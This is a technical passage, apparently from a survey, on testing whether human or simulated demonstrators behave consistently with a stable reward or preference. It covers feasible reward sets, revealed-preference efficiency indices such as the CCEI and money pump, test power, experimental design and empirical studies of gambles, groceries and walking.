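where $\varepsilon_k$ is the declared bound. The feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies all of these conditions, and a linear program can search it. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set. It does shrink if the new bound is smaller than the loss the demonstrator would suffer under some reward still in the set, so a generous bound may add no information.

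The basic set of compatible rewards is never empty, because a constant reward gives every policy the same total, so no demonstrator does worse than the best policy. An empty set would mean that no reward is compatible with all the demonstrators and their bounds. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also assume that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward, so their guarantees apply to consistent data.

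Almost constant rewards also pass. In their theory, rewards are never negative and add up to 1, and no policy can lose more than the largest single entry. Any reward with no entry above $\varepsilon_k$ therefore fits demonstrator $k$, whatever that demonstrator did. In a world with 2,000 state-action pairs, a bound of 0.01 allows every reward spread evenly over 100 or more pairs.

The set can become empty if we add information that excludes such rewards. Suppose two drivers both start in the left lane, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. One stays there and the other moves to the right lane for good. If the lanes differ in reward by $g$, whichever driver chose the worse lane loses $0.9g$. If each driver can lose at most 0.1, the lanes can differ by at most 0.11. If we know from other evidence that both drivers consider one lane better by at least 0.5, the set is empty.

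If no reward satisfies all the constraints, the test does not show why. The drivers may want different things, or one of them may be further from optimal than declared. The outside information could also be wrong, or the recorded frequencies too imprecise. One can raise the bounds together until some reward fits, and the smallest bound that works then measures how far the data are from consistency. For users who don't know the bounds, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues instead suggest starting with mild values and lowering them while tracking how badly the learned reward violates the conditions.

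In their main experiment, 20 simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, each knowing only one. Under the reward their method recovered, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. For a likelihood method based on softmax choice, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55. The demonstrators were programmed with a common goal, so a shared reward existed by design, whereas a group of human drivers might not have one.

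### A risk-averse person can look inconsistent

All of these sequential tests except Kalman's add up rewards and compare averages, so they assume that the person is risk-neutral about the total. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. A person chooses between a safe 50 euros and a risky option that pays either 150 euros or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to choose the safe option if they have earned nothing so far, and the risky one if they have already earned 1,000 euros.

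The state is the same in both cases, because the earlier earnings do not affect what can happen next. The standard model can explain the two choices only as an exact tie. If the person would give up a euro each time to keep their choice, the options are not tied, so no reward fits.

Yet the person may have a perfectly stable goal. Suppose the risky option pays 150 euros half the time, and the person maximizes the average square root of their total earnings:

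| Already earned | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 6.12 |
| 1,000 | 32.40 | 32.77 |

The safe option is better in the first row and the risky one in the second, so one utility function explains both choices.

Lazzati and Metelli model the person as maximizing the average of $U(\text{total reward})$, where $U$ is an unknown increasing function. To compute the best behaviour, they add the reward earned so far to the state and apply $U$ to the total at the end. We did the same when we spliced demonstrations together and made "toll already paid" part of the state. The hypothesis still fails if the person has opposite strict preferences on two occasions with the same earnings and the same options, or if they choose a gamble that gives less reward than another at every quantile.

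Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and learn only the utility $U$, just as constraint inference learns only the constraint. Risk aversion is easy to confuse with a constraint. The risky option pays 75 euros on average, so if someone with no earnings keeps choosing the safe 50, a method that assumes risk neutrality will infer that something forbids the risky option. Raising the prize can distinguish the two explanations, like the commuter's bonus for using the village road. A person with the square-root utility accepts the gamble once the prize exceeds 200 euros.

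Researchers can also remove chance from the tasks. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if every action has only one possible outcome, $U$ has no effect on which policies are optimal, because any increasing function ranks the totals in the same order. If a person fails a sequential test on such tasks, their attitude to risk is not the reason, but a discount rate that changes as a reward gets closer could be.

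## Measure the inconsistency and check the power of the test

A shopper with a single contradiction in a hundred purchases fails an exact test of GARP, just as someone who buys at random probably would. Varian argued that exact optimization isn't a very interesting hypothesis, because real firms and shoppers are unlikely to satisfy it, and with enough data a statistical test will reject even someone who comes very close. He proposed instead measuring how much the departures from optimization cost.

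The opposite mistake is to call people consistent when their menus gave them almost no chance to contradict themselves. A violation score therefore needs to come with an estimate of the test's power, which is the chance that it detects inconsistent behaviour.

### Five scores for an unknown goal

In the two-bundle example, a person bought 2 apples and 4 loaves when apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, then 4 apples and 2 loaves when apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1. Each purchase cost 10, but the other bundle would have cost 8 at the same prices.

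The most common score is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It weakens the revealed preference relation by a factor $e$ between 0 and 1, so that a purchase $x_t$ counts as preferred to $x_s$ only if

$$p_t\cdot x_s \;\le\; e\; p_t\cdot x_t .$$

With $e = 0.9$, for example, we ignore any rejected bundle that cost more than 90 percent of what the person spent. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of $e$ at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80 percent of what the person spent, so the CCEI is 0.8.

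Varian's index allows a separate $e_t$ for each purchase and keeps them as close to 1 as possible on average. Here, weakening one of the two comparisons is enough, so one $e_t$ drops to just under 0.8 and the other stays at 1, for an average of 0.9.

The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest consistent subset of the choices, which here is one choice out of two. It amounts to restricting each $e_t$ to 0 or 1.

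The money pump index is a hypothetical trader's profit divided by the trader's sales. Suppose the trader buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for 8 at the first prices, and 2 apples and 4 loaves for 8 at the second prices, then sells the person each bundle for the 10 that the person was willing to pay. The profit is 4 on sales of 20, so the index is $(2+2)/20 = 0.2$. If the purchases contain several cycles, researchers usually average their values. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases and three cycles, whose values of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2 average about 0.19.

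Dean and Martin's minimum cost index is the lowest total cost of ignoring enough comparisons to break every cycle, divided by total spending. The cost of ignoring a comparison is the difference between what the person spent and what the other bundle would have cost. In the example, ignoring either comparison costs 2 and total spending is 20, so the index is 0.1.

The next table adds the three-purchase cycle from the section on GARP. Each purchase in that cycle cost 22, and the bundle it was revealed preferred to would have cost 13 at the same prices.

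| Score | Value for perfect consistency | Two-bundle example | Three-purchase cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Varian's index, averaged | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Houtman-Maks | All choices | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Money pump | 0 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Minimum cost | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The first person is more consistent by every score except the Houtman-Maks index, by which the second is more consistent. That index depends on how many choices must be removed to make the rest consistent, regardless of how large their contradictions are, while the other scores depend on the money at stake.

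Ties cause trouble for several of these scores. The earlier shopper preferred six apples to two loaves, and later bought two loaves for 6 when six apples would have cost exactly 6. She violates GARP, but any $e$ below 1 removes the tie, so her CCEI is 1. Her minimum cost index is 0, because ignoring a tie adds nothing to it. Her money pump index is $2/12$, or about 0.17, but it drops to 0 if a loaf costs one cent less the second time. Andrews mentions such jumps as a drawback of the money pump index, and proves that random prices solve the problem for the CCEI. If the experimenter draws each set of prices independently from a continuous range, and the person spends the whole budget each time and responds only to the current prices and income, then a CCEI of 1 means, with probability one, that GARP holds.

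Only the Houtman-Maks index applies directly to choices without prices, such as the commuter's routes. We can count how many mornings we would have to drop before the rest fit a stable preference. The CCEI is computed by shrinking a budget, and sometimes there is more than one way to shrink it. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) describes this problem for workers who choose their wage, among other things. We could reduce the wage alone or shift the whole budget, and the CCEI's definition doesn't specify which.

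### Computing them

The CCEI is easy to compute by bisection. One tests GARP at $e = 1$, then at one half, then at a quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. Ten such tests give the CCEI to within a thousandth. Finding it exactly takes little more work, because the test result can change only where $e$ equals the cost of some rejected bundle divided by the spending at those prices. With 25 purchases, there are at most 600 such ratios.

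The other scores are harder to compute, because they require deciding which of many overlapping cycles to break and where. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that computing Varian's index is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every data set as the number of purchases grows. For the Houtman-Maks index, they show that no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true one unless P = NP. Scoring is also harder than testing in surveys with an unknown ideal point, for which He and Hu give a fast test but prove that finding the largest consistent set of answers is NP-hard.

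Integer programming solves many cases of practical size anyway. For the Houtman-Maks index, give each of the $T$ purchases a utility $V_t$ between 0 and 1 and a switch $k_t$, which is 1 if we keep the purchase and 0 if we drop it. Then maximize the number of purchases kept, $\sum_t k_t$, subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
V_t &\ge V_s - (1-k_t) && \text{if } p_t\cdot x_s \le p_t\cdot x_t, \\
V_t &\ge V_s + \tfrac1T - \left(1+\tfrac1T\right)(1-k_t) && \text{if } p_t\cdot x_s < p_t\cdot x_t .
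\end{aligned}$$

When $k_t = 1$, the purchase must have at least as much utility as anything the person could have afforded, and strictly more than anything cheaper. When $k_t = 0$, both conditions hold automatically. In the two-bundle example, keeping both purchases would require $V_1 > V_2$ and $V_2 > V_1$, so one switch must be 0. For the minimum cost index, we give each comparison its own switch and minimize the total cost of the comparisons we turn off. Kader notes that solvers for such programs are typically very fast.

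For the money pump, the maximum and minimum over all cycles are easy to compute, but computing the average is NP-hard. Among 25 purchases there are more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader's method samples cycles by putting the purchases in a random order, taking a set of $(T-1)^2$ cycles that this order defines (576 for 25 purchases), and weighting them to correct for some lengths turning up more often than others. It repeats this with new orders. For 396 households that violated GARP in supermarket data, the calculation took seconds. The results were close to those of an older shortcut that uses only cycles of up to four purchases.

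### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Many papers describe a CCEI of 0.8 as "wasting 20 percent of income". Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes a level of well-being the person could have reached for less, and that this can't be utility in the usual sense, since no utility function explains the choices. Waste might instead mean what the person could have saved on the same bundles. Echenique tests this idea with two purchases that cost 1 each, where the rejected bundle would have cost 0.5 in one case and 0.8 in the other. The CCEI is 0.8, because breaking the cycle at its weakest comparison is enough. But buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35 percent rather than 20.

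His other objection matters more for learning from demonstrations, because it concerns people whose goals change. Suppose Alice and Bob each have the same two "selves". One spends 10 percent of the budget on the first of two goods, and the other spends 90 percent on it. Over ten periods with alternating prices, Alice's second self makes one choice, while Bob's makes five. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, since a single pair of conflicting purchases determines it. The Houtman-Maks index separates them, because we have to drop only one of Alice's purchases to make the rest consistent, but five of Bob's.

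The CCEI can even rank the less consistent of two people as more consistent. In an example with four goods, one person's two selves each split their money evenly between two goods, with no good in common, and the CCEI is 0.42. Another person's two selves each put nearly all their money into a different good. The usual distance between the selves' spending shares is larger for the second person, about 1.41 compared with 1, but the CCEI is also higher, at about 0.5. Echenique points out that Varian's index and the money pump have the same problem.

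Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the CCEI by stating exactly what it measures. A CCEI of 0.8 means that, under some reasonable utility function, the person could not have saved materially more than 20 percent on any purchase without losing utility. It also means that, under every reasonable utility function, the person could have saved about 20 percent on at least one purchase without losing utility.

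The two-bundle example shows how this works. With $a$ apples and $b$ loaves, take the utility

$$U(a,b) = \min\{\,2a+b,\; a+2b\,\}.$$

Both bundles have a utility of 8, and at either set of prices the cheapest way to get a utility of 8 costs 8. The person spent 10 each time, so they wasted a fifth of their spending on both purchases. Under a different utility function, one that fits the first purchase perfectly, they wasted money only on the second. The index therefore doesn't measure how much of the person's total income was wasted.

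Echenique recommends this wording, so the dispute about waste is largely settled. Some recent work still uses a softened form of the older language. For example, *Ever since Ellsberg* describes the shortfall as an upper bound on the fraction of each budget that a subject leaves on the table.

The objection about unstable preferences is still open. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) answers that cost inefficiency relies only on observable data, whereas describing violations as changes of preference requires knowing preferences, which nobody observes. That is a good reason to use the CCEI to describe purchases, but a weaker one to use it to test whether a demonstrator has a stable goal, because then we want to measure the instability itself. Echenique advises reporting several scores, and for demonstrations these should include the Houtman-Maks index, although it counts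 a one-cent contradiction the same as a large one.

### The score for a known goal

If the reward is known, we can measure the loss directly. In Varian's version for firms, the score is the percentage of extra profit that the firm would have made by carrying out a plan from another period. For a demonstration $x_t$ with a known positive reward $r_t$, the share of attainable reward that the person lost is

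$$\ell_t = 1 - \frac{r_t(x_t)}{\max_s r_t(x_s)},$$

where the maximum runs over the person's observed choices that were on the menu in task $t$, including $x_t$ itself. The bakery made 22 in May and could have made 27, so it lost 19 percent. The driver who chose the wrong style on both trips earned 9 instead of 11 each time, a loss of 18 percent. Someone who alternates between routes worth 10 and 9 loses 10 percent on every second trip, or 5 percent on average.

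Varian suggests reporting every loss, or the average or maximum loss, and thinks 5 percent is probably a reasonable limit for calling a firm more or less optimizing. The losses are minimum estimates, because the constraint may allow better options that the person never chose.

Reporting the loss as a percentage makes sense only if the reward has a natural zero, as profit does. If we add 100 to the reward of both routes, the person's choices stay the same, but the loss on the worse route falls from 10 percent to under 1 percent. For a commuter who wants to arrive early, it is safer to report the loss in minutes and to set the acceptable number before looking at the data.

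### How often would random choices pass?

Suppose someone picks a point at random along each of the two budget lines in the apples-and-loaves example, with every point equally likely. The first line runs from 0 to 10 apples. It crosses the second where the person buys 3⅓ of each good. A choice on the first line can be part of a contradiction only if it would have cost less than 10 at the second prices, which is true when it contains fewer than 3⅓ apples. That is a third of the line. The same goes for the second line with loaves in place of apples. GARP fails only if both choices fall in these thirds, so the probability is

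$$\frac13 \times \frac13 = \frac19 .$$

Random behaviour passes eight times in nine, and a pass on these two budgets says little about the person who made the choices.

Allowing some inconsistency lowers the power further. If we count only a CCEI below 0.9 as a failure, the random chooser fails 7 percent of the time instead of 11. With a cutoff of 0.8, it fails only 4 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore calculate power at the same cutoff they apply to people.

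This benchmark comes from Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. With more than a few budgets, researchers estimate it by simulation. R Documentation's *Computes the Bronars power index for a given axiom* describes free software that generates many random consumers who spend each budget in full, then counts how many violate the axiom.

The random-choice benchmark can miss differences that matter. Echenique gives an example with three goods, where one self spends 98 percent of the money on good 2 and the other spends 98 percent on good 3. In one experiment, good 3 is cheap when the first self chooses and good 2 is cheap when the second does, and the CCEI is about 0.2. In another, good 1 is cheap when the second self chooses, and there is no violation. Random choosers fail equally often in both experiments, because the two differ only in how the goods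 are labeled. Before collecting data, it is therefore worth simulating the specific inconsistency one suspects, such as a driver whose following distance drifts during the day.

Uniformly random choice is also an arbitrary model of irrational behaviour. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) points out that different distributions give different power, and that real choices may look nothing like uniform ones. It also notes that the usual cutoffs for the CCEI have little justification. Varian admitted to suggesting 0.95 for sentimental reasons, and others use 0.90 because most random choices in one experiment scored below it. The paper's alternative is to take the proportions in which the person bought the goods under each budget, shuffle them among the same budgets, and compute the CCEI for every shuffle. If the person chose at random, the original order should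 score no better than a typical shuffle.

The two-bundle example has only one other order, in which the person buys 5 apples and 2.5 loaves at the first prices, and 2.5 apples and 5 loaves at the second. These purchases are consistent, with a CCEI of 1. The actual order scores worse, so it gives no evidence against random choice. Two purchases can never give strong evidence, because even the better order would come up half the time by chance. Four purchases have 24 orders, just enough for a test at the 5 percent level.

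### Predictive success

When most people pass a test, Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, warn that this may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that almost anything would have passed. They separate the two with a measure that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991:

$$\text{predictive success} = \text{share of people who pass} - \text{share of possible behaviour that passes}.$$

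The second share is 1 minus Bronars' power. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that people pass about as often as random choosers.

If 95 percent of people pass on the two budgets above, predictive success is only $0.95 - 0.89 = 0.06$. Even if everyone passed, it would be 0.11. If 80 percent of people pass a harder test, and random behaviour passes it 25 percent of the time, predictive success is 0.55, although more people fail. Predictive success describes a group, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular demonstrator is consistent.

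### More goods make the test weaker

Comparing more goods at once might make people contradict themselves more often, but it also increases the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* proves that, for a fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods rises, provided relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying.

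The proof uses the fact that every cycle has at least one step where the average good is more expensive at the prices of the first purchase than at the prices of the purchase it beats. The beaten bundle is affordable at the first purchase's prices only if it is concentrated on the goods that are relatively cheap at those prices. A random bundle of two goods is often concentrated enough, but a random bundle of twenty usually spreads the money too evenly.

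In simulations with price variation like that in grocery data from Denver, random behaviour passes the test more than 90 percent of the time with ten purchases once there are nine goods. Even with 50 purchases, it passes 95 percent of the time at 20 goods. Smaller differences in relative prices make random behaviour easier to detect, because the budgets then cross more often. With 25 purchases, halving the spread of log prices raises the number of goods at which random behaviour passes 90 percent of the time from 14 to 42.

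Assuming more about the preference also makes the test more powerful. If the goods fall into groups, and the shopper's preferences within each group don't depend on the goods outside it, the choices have to be consistent within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and ten purchases, random behaviour passes the unrestricted test 99.96 percent of the time. With six groups of four goods, it passes at most 7 percent of the time. But a failure may then mean only that the grouping was wrong.

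These figures are for choosers who spread their money uniformly at random. Real shoppers buy a few goods and ignore most others, so the test may detect their inconsistencies at higher rates than these. The theorem is about budgets rather than driving, but a hypothesis whose reward may depend on dozens of features of a drive is similarly free to fit any demonstrations, which is a reason to choose a few features beforehand. An experimenter looking for longer cycles needs at least three goods, and so has to accept some loss of power.

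### Designing the data

Budgets have to cross before choices can conflict. If a shopper's income rises every year while relative prices hardly change, each new budget contains all the old ones, and she can't violate GARP whatever she buys. The budgets should also cross near the bundles people are likely to choose. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, compare an experiment on generosity with one on gambling. The gambling experiment had more budgets and found more violations, but Andreoni and colleagues consider the generosity experiment's design more efficient. People's choices in that experiment clustered near the points where the budgets crossed, so the budgets were better placed to expose a contradiction.

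*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* finds that choosing each new budget to pass exactly through the person's last choice can weaken the test when prices vary widely. With ten goods and 20 purchases, random behaviour passed 97 percent of the time under this design, against 77 percent when the budgets did not depend on earlier choices. This happens because an extreme set of prices can push the next budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others.

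More tasks raise the power quickly, even simple repetitions. If the random chooser faces each of the two budgets in the example $k$ times, GARP fails when at least one choice on each line falls in the critical third. The probability is

$$\left(1 - \left(\tfrac23\right)^k\right)^2 ,$$

which is 11 percent for one round, 75 percent for five and 97 percent for ten. Repetition is less useful against someone who makes the same choice every time, so new prices are better where the experimenter can set them. In shopping records, researchers can only select. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, kept only customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, to be sure of enough power.

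For a commuter with a known goal and a hidden constraint, the stakes should vary too. Once she has taken the village road for a large bonus, every later morning when it is the fastest route and she doesn't take it counts against the hypothesis. The time it saves on later mornings should vary, and should sometimes exceed the margin of error. If the village road never saves more than a minute and the margin is two minutes, she will pass the test whatever she does.

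### Why careful experts pass on a single task

Most demonstrations for machine learning come from people or programs that perform one task many times and do it well. Suppose the reward is unknown and a shopper faces the same prices and spends the same amount every week. All her bundles cost the same, so none is strictly revealed preferred to another, and GARP holds even if she fills her basket at random. The test therefore has no power, however many weeks of data it includes.

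When the reward is known, repeated demonstrations can fail the exact test. But a skilled driver who covers the same route 40 times in 29 to 30 minutes never loses more than about 3 percent, which is within Varian's limit. Her drives would look the same if she kept a different distance on other roads, or if her constraints changed whenever she was in a hurry. Researchers can make a pass more likely still by discarding runs that violated the constraint, as they did for the 2022 benchmark.

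Demonstrations from a beginner would fail the test more often, but many of the failures would reflect a lack of skill. A better way to find out whether an expert has a stable limit is to give the same expert different tasks, in which an option from one task would earn clearly more in another. For example, a driver could make the same trip with and without a deadline, in light and heavy traffic, and with a bonus per minute saved that varies from trip to trip.

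## Compare the score with those of people already tested

To judge whether a CCEI of 0.94 is high or low for a human demonstrator, we need other people's scores on similar budgets and the score that random choices would get on the same budgets. Economists have collected such scores for gifts, snacks, gambles and groceries. There are fewer scores to compare with for human movement, because the studies below fit models to people's paths without first testing whether the paths are consistent.

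### Gifts and snacks

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger. A token might be worth 1 point to the student who kept it and 2 points to the stranger, or the reverse, so the number of points a student gave up to give the stranger one point changed from one decision to the next. Most students made eight of these decisions, and the last group made eleven.

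*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry) tested 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each participant saw 11 lists of three to seven combinations of potato chips and juice boxes, and picked one combination from each list. They could revise their choices twice, and then received the snacks they had picked from one of the lists.

| Participants | People | Budgets each | Pass GARP exactly | Mean CCEI | Random choices that pass |
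|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students dividing money | 142 | 8 | 91% | 0.997 | 24% |
| Students dividing money | 34 | 11 | 85% | 1.00 | 14% |
| Second graders | 31 | 11 | 26% | 0.93 | 2% |
| Sixth graders | 42 | 11 | 62% | 0.96 | 2% |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 11 | 65% | 0.94 | 2% |

The random choices in the last column are drawn from the choices participants made on each budget. If every point on a budget line is equally likely instead, 22 percent of random choosers pass Andreoni and Miller's eight-budget test, and 5 percent pass the eleven-budget test. Predictive success is then 0.69 with eight budgets and 0.80 with eleven, although more students failed the longer test. For the snacks, equally likely choices have a mean CCEI of 0.65, so even the second graders' choices were far from random.

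The undergraduates passed slightly more often than the sixth graders but had a slightly lower mean score, because their failures were larger on average. A demonstrator's score is therefore easier to interpret alongside both the pass rate and the mean score.

Some students who divided money were consistent because they followed a simple rule. Andreoni and Miller found that 40 of the 176 students kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same payoff, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them. Anyone who sticks to one of these rules passes GARP automatically. Such people are ideal demonstrators, since a few choices are enough to guess the rule.

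GARP also assumes that more is better. Andreoni and Miller gave the last group five extra decisions in which a student could only raise or lower both payoffs together, and 23 percent showed that they did not always prefer more money.

People who know the test can pass it on purpose. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried graduate students and faculty in economics as their adult comparison group. Most chose extreme bundles and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than getting the snacks they liked. This is a good reason not to tell demonstrators how their choices will be scored.

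Experiments with more goods have found more failures. In Sippel (1997), students chose among eight goods on ten budgets. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 24 of the 42 students (57 percent) violated GARP, while Andreoni and Miller put the share at 95 percent. In a similar experiment by Mattei (2000), with eight goods and 20 budgets, 30 to 50 percent of participants failed. Random choices are more likely to satisfy GARP when there are more goods, but people may also find it harder to keep track of what they want.

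### Gambles

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, collected 50 choices from each of 93 students and staff at Berkeley. For each choice, the participant clicked on a budget line to divide tokens between two accounts, and a random draw decided which account paid out. Chen and colleagues report a mean CCEI of 0.937 for this experiment.

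Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran the same task online with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands (*Who Is (More) Rational?*, 2013). The mean score was only 0.881, even though each person faced 25 budgets instead of 50 and so had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Younger, richer and better educated people scored higher. Scores from a university laboratory therefore set too high a standard for demonstrators from the general population.

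A few of the people in Berkeley chose much as constraint inference assumes. Of the 47 participants who faced equal odds, three kept ten tokens in each account and put the rest into the cheaper one. Someone would choose this way if they wanted the highest expected payout but had a rule never to end up with fewer than ten tokens, or if they had no rule but valued the first ten tokens far more than later ones. As with the commuter who never takes the village road, passing the test is consistent with either explanation.

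Another participant split the tokens evenly when the prices were close and put everything into the cheaper account when they were far apart. Choi and colleagues show that a single stable preference can produce this pattern if the person feels an outcome below the safe amount as a loss, even though the person seems to switch between two goals, extreme caution and indifference to risk. Over half of their participants had a significant degree of this aversion to loss, which expected utility theory does not allow.

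*Ever since Ellsberg* reports a harder version with three accounts, two of which had unknown odds. Of 154 people, 20 (13 percent) satisfied GARP exactly, and at least 68 percent had a CCEI above 0.9. When the test also required choices to fit expected utility with equal odds, only 29 percent scored above 0.9. A constrained decision process assumes that people maximize an expected total, so the high GARP scores overstate how well such a model would fit these people.

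### Groceries

Researchers set the budget in an experiment, but with shopping records they have to reconstruct it from prices and quantities, and small errors can change the result. Harbaugh and colleagues describe a study by Battalio and others (1973) in which patients at a psychiatric hospital bought goods at a commissary while the researchers made large price changes. Between 5 and 50 percent of the patients violated revealed preference, depending on how the researchers treated errors in the purchase records.

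Chen and colleagues list mean CCEIs for two studies of households that used supermarket scanner data. The mean is 0.976 in the 2011 study by Echenique, Lee and Shum, and 0.99 in the 2016 study by Dean and Martin. Both means are higher than in either experiment by Choi and colleagues, but they do not show that people shop more carefully than they gamble, because relative prices vary less in shops than in experiments. The budgets therefore cross less often, and even random purchases can score well.

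Both studies also had to guess some prices. Echenique, Lee and Shum assumed that all customers faced the same price for an item, and Dean and Martin assumed a single price for all items in a category. A customer who bought only the cheap cuts of meat may appear consistent or inconsistent because the assumed price differs from what she paid.

### The same shoppers in two settings

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently between gambles also shop consistently. They worked with a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China and invited regular customers to an experiment in the stores. The 1,055 who came each made 22 choices, dividing 100 tokens between two accounts each time. Each account had its own exchange rate for cash and a 50 percent chance of paying out. The researchers also had two years of purchase records for these customers, which they summarized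 as the kilograms of meat and vegetables bought each month and the average price each customer faced.

| | 22 gambles | 24 months of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Pass GARP exactly | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Mean CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Mean CCEI of random choices | 0.635 | 0.847 |
| Clearly more consistent than their own choices in shuffled order | 77% | 23% |

The mean scores are almost the same, but the score in the gambles is better evidence of a stable preference. It is 84 percent of the way from the random score to a perfect 1, compared with 65 percent in the supermarket. At the 5 percent level, the shuffle test in the last row distinguished about three quarters of participants from random choosers in the gambles, but fewer than a quarter in the supermarket.

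A person's CCEI for gambles was uncorrelated with their CCEI for groceries (rank correlation −0.011), so knowing which of two shoppers was more consistent in the gambles did not help predict which was more consistent in the supermarket. The correlation was also close to zero for the other scores, at 0.050 for the Houtman-Maks index, −0.006 for the money pump and −0.007 for the minimum cost index. Adjusting for the different power of each shopper's budgets did not change the result.

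The settings differ both in what people were choosing and in how they chose it. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks with 22 rounds each. One was the same gamble, another was a division of money with a stranger, and in the last they spent 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes at prices like those in the store. The scores were moderately correlated:

- 0.41 between gambles and giving
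- 0.31 between gambles and food
- 0.25 between giving and food

People who chose more consistently in the gambles also tended to choose more consistently about food when the food choices were part of an experiment. So the difference between gambles and food does not by itself explain why the correlation with real purchases was zero.

People may also have carried a habit from one task to the other. About a quarter of the participants chose near the middle of the line whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the gambles, 45 percent also did it in the giving task, compared with 20 percent of the others. A person who uses the same shortcut in both tasks will get similar scores, even if their preferences about risk and about strangers are unrelated.

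Another possible explanation is that the supermarket score is too noisy to correlate with anything. When Chen and colleagues compared one two-year period with another for 938 customers, the scores correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. Between different pairs of food categories, the correlations ran from −0.05 to 0.17. But noise does not seem to be the whole explanation. Suppose that a single trait made people consistent in both settings, and that each score measured it imperfectly. If two supermarket scores for the same person correlate at about 0.15, and two experimental scores at 0.41, the correlation between one of each should be about

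$$\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.41} \approx 0.25 .$$

With 1,055 people, the margin of error around the observed −0.01 is about 0.06. The calculation is rough because these reliability figures come from other groups of customers, but the gap is large.

Practice may explain part of it. In the gambles, the mean CCEI rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second, as people got used to an unfamiliar task. Both are higher than the score for all 22 rounds because fewer choices give fewer chances for contradictions. In the supermarket, people who shopped more often were more consistent, by about 0.024 for every ten extra shopping days a month. Shopping frequency was not significantly related to scores in the gambles.

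Tastes also shifted with the season. Chen and colleagues scored each shopper's spring and autumn purchases separately, and then together. Combining the two seasons lowered the CCEI by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when they split the same purchases at random. The difference is statistically significant but small. In spring, when vegetables are at their best, people bought more of them relative to meat.

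These results seem to contradict Choi and colleagues, who conclude from the Dutch panel that the score reflects an ability to make good decisions across domains. Their evidence is that when the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, the household had 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and occupation. The findings can both be true, because people who are careful with gambles may also be careful with savings without being any more consistent about vegetables.

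A high score on a money task is therefore not evidence that a driver has a stable following distance. The low correlations between food categories suggest that a driver who passes on motorways may also need a separate test in town, although none of these studies included driving. It is safest to test the choices from which the system will learn.

### People who walk around obstacles

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied constraint inference to recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room, with the floor divided into one-foot squares. The constraint was an obstacle on the floor, so they knew which constraint the method should find even though the demonstrators were human.

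The researchers first fitted a reward to walks across the empty floor, assuming softmax choice, so they did not have to guess the walkers' goal. Their program then used the walks with the obstacle in place to infer forbidden squares one at a time, as in the earlier grid example, and stopped when adding another hardly improved the fit.

The program found the obstacle but missed some of its squares, because forbidding the others already made those unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. A looser stopping rule would have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false constraints.

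Scobee and Sastry fitted a model and did not test whether the walkers were consistent. Their method requires that no demonstration breaks the constraint. If one volunteer had cut a corner of the obstacle, the program could not have marked the square they crossed as forbidden, even if the other 15 had avoided it.

One could also use recordings like these for a consistency test. Since all the volunteers faced the same obstacle, one could splice their walks together, like the commuter's drives, and look for routes that earn clearly more reward than a volunteer's own walk. As a control, one could fit the reward to half of the walks across the empty floor and search for constraints in the other half. Any constraint found there would be false, so the number found would show how often ordinary variation in walking looks like a constraint.

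*X-MEN* (Ding and Xue, 2022), a later study with 10 volunteers, reversed the problem by giving a program the constraints and having it learn the reward. The walkers had to avoid obstacles, pass through a certain point, and not move in the same direction more than three times in a row. Every route the program generated obeyed these rules, because the method rejects any that do not.

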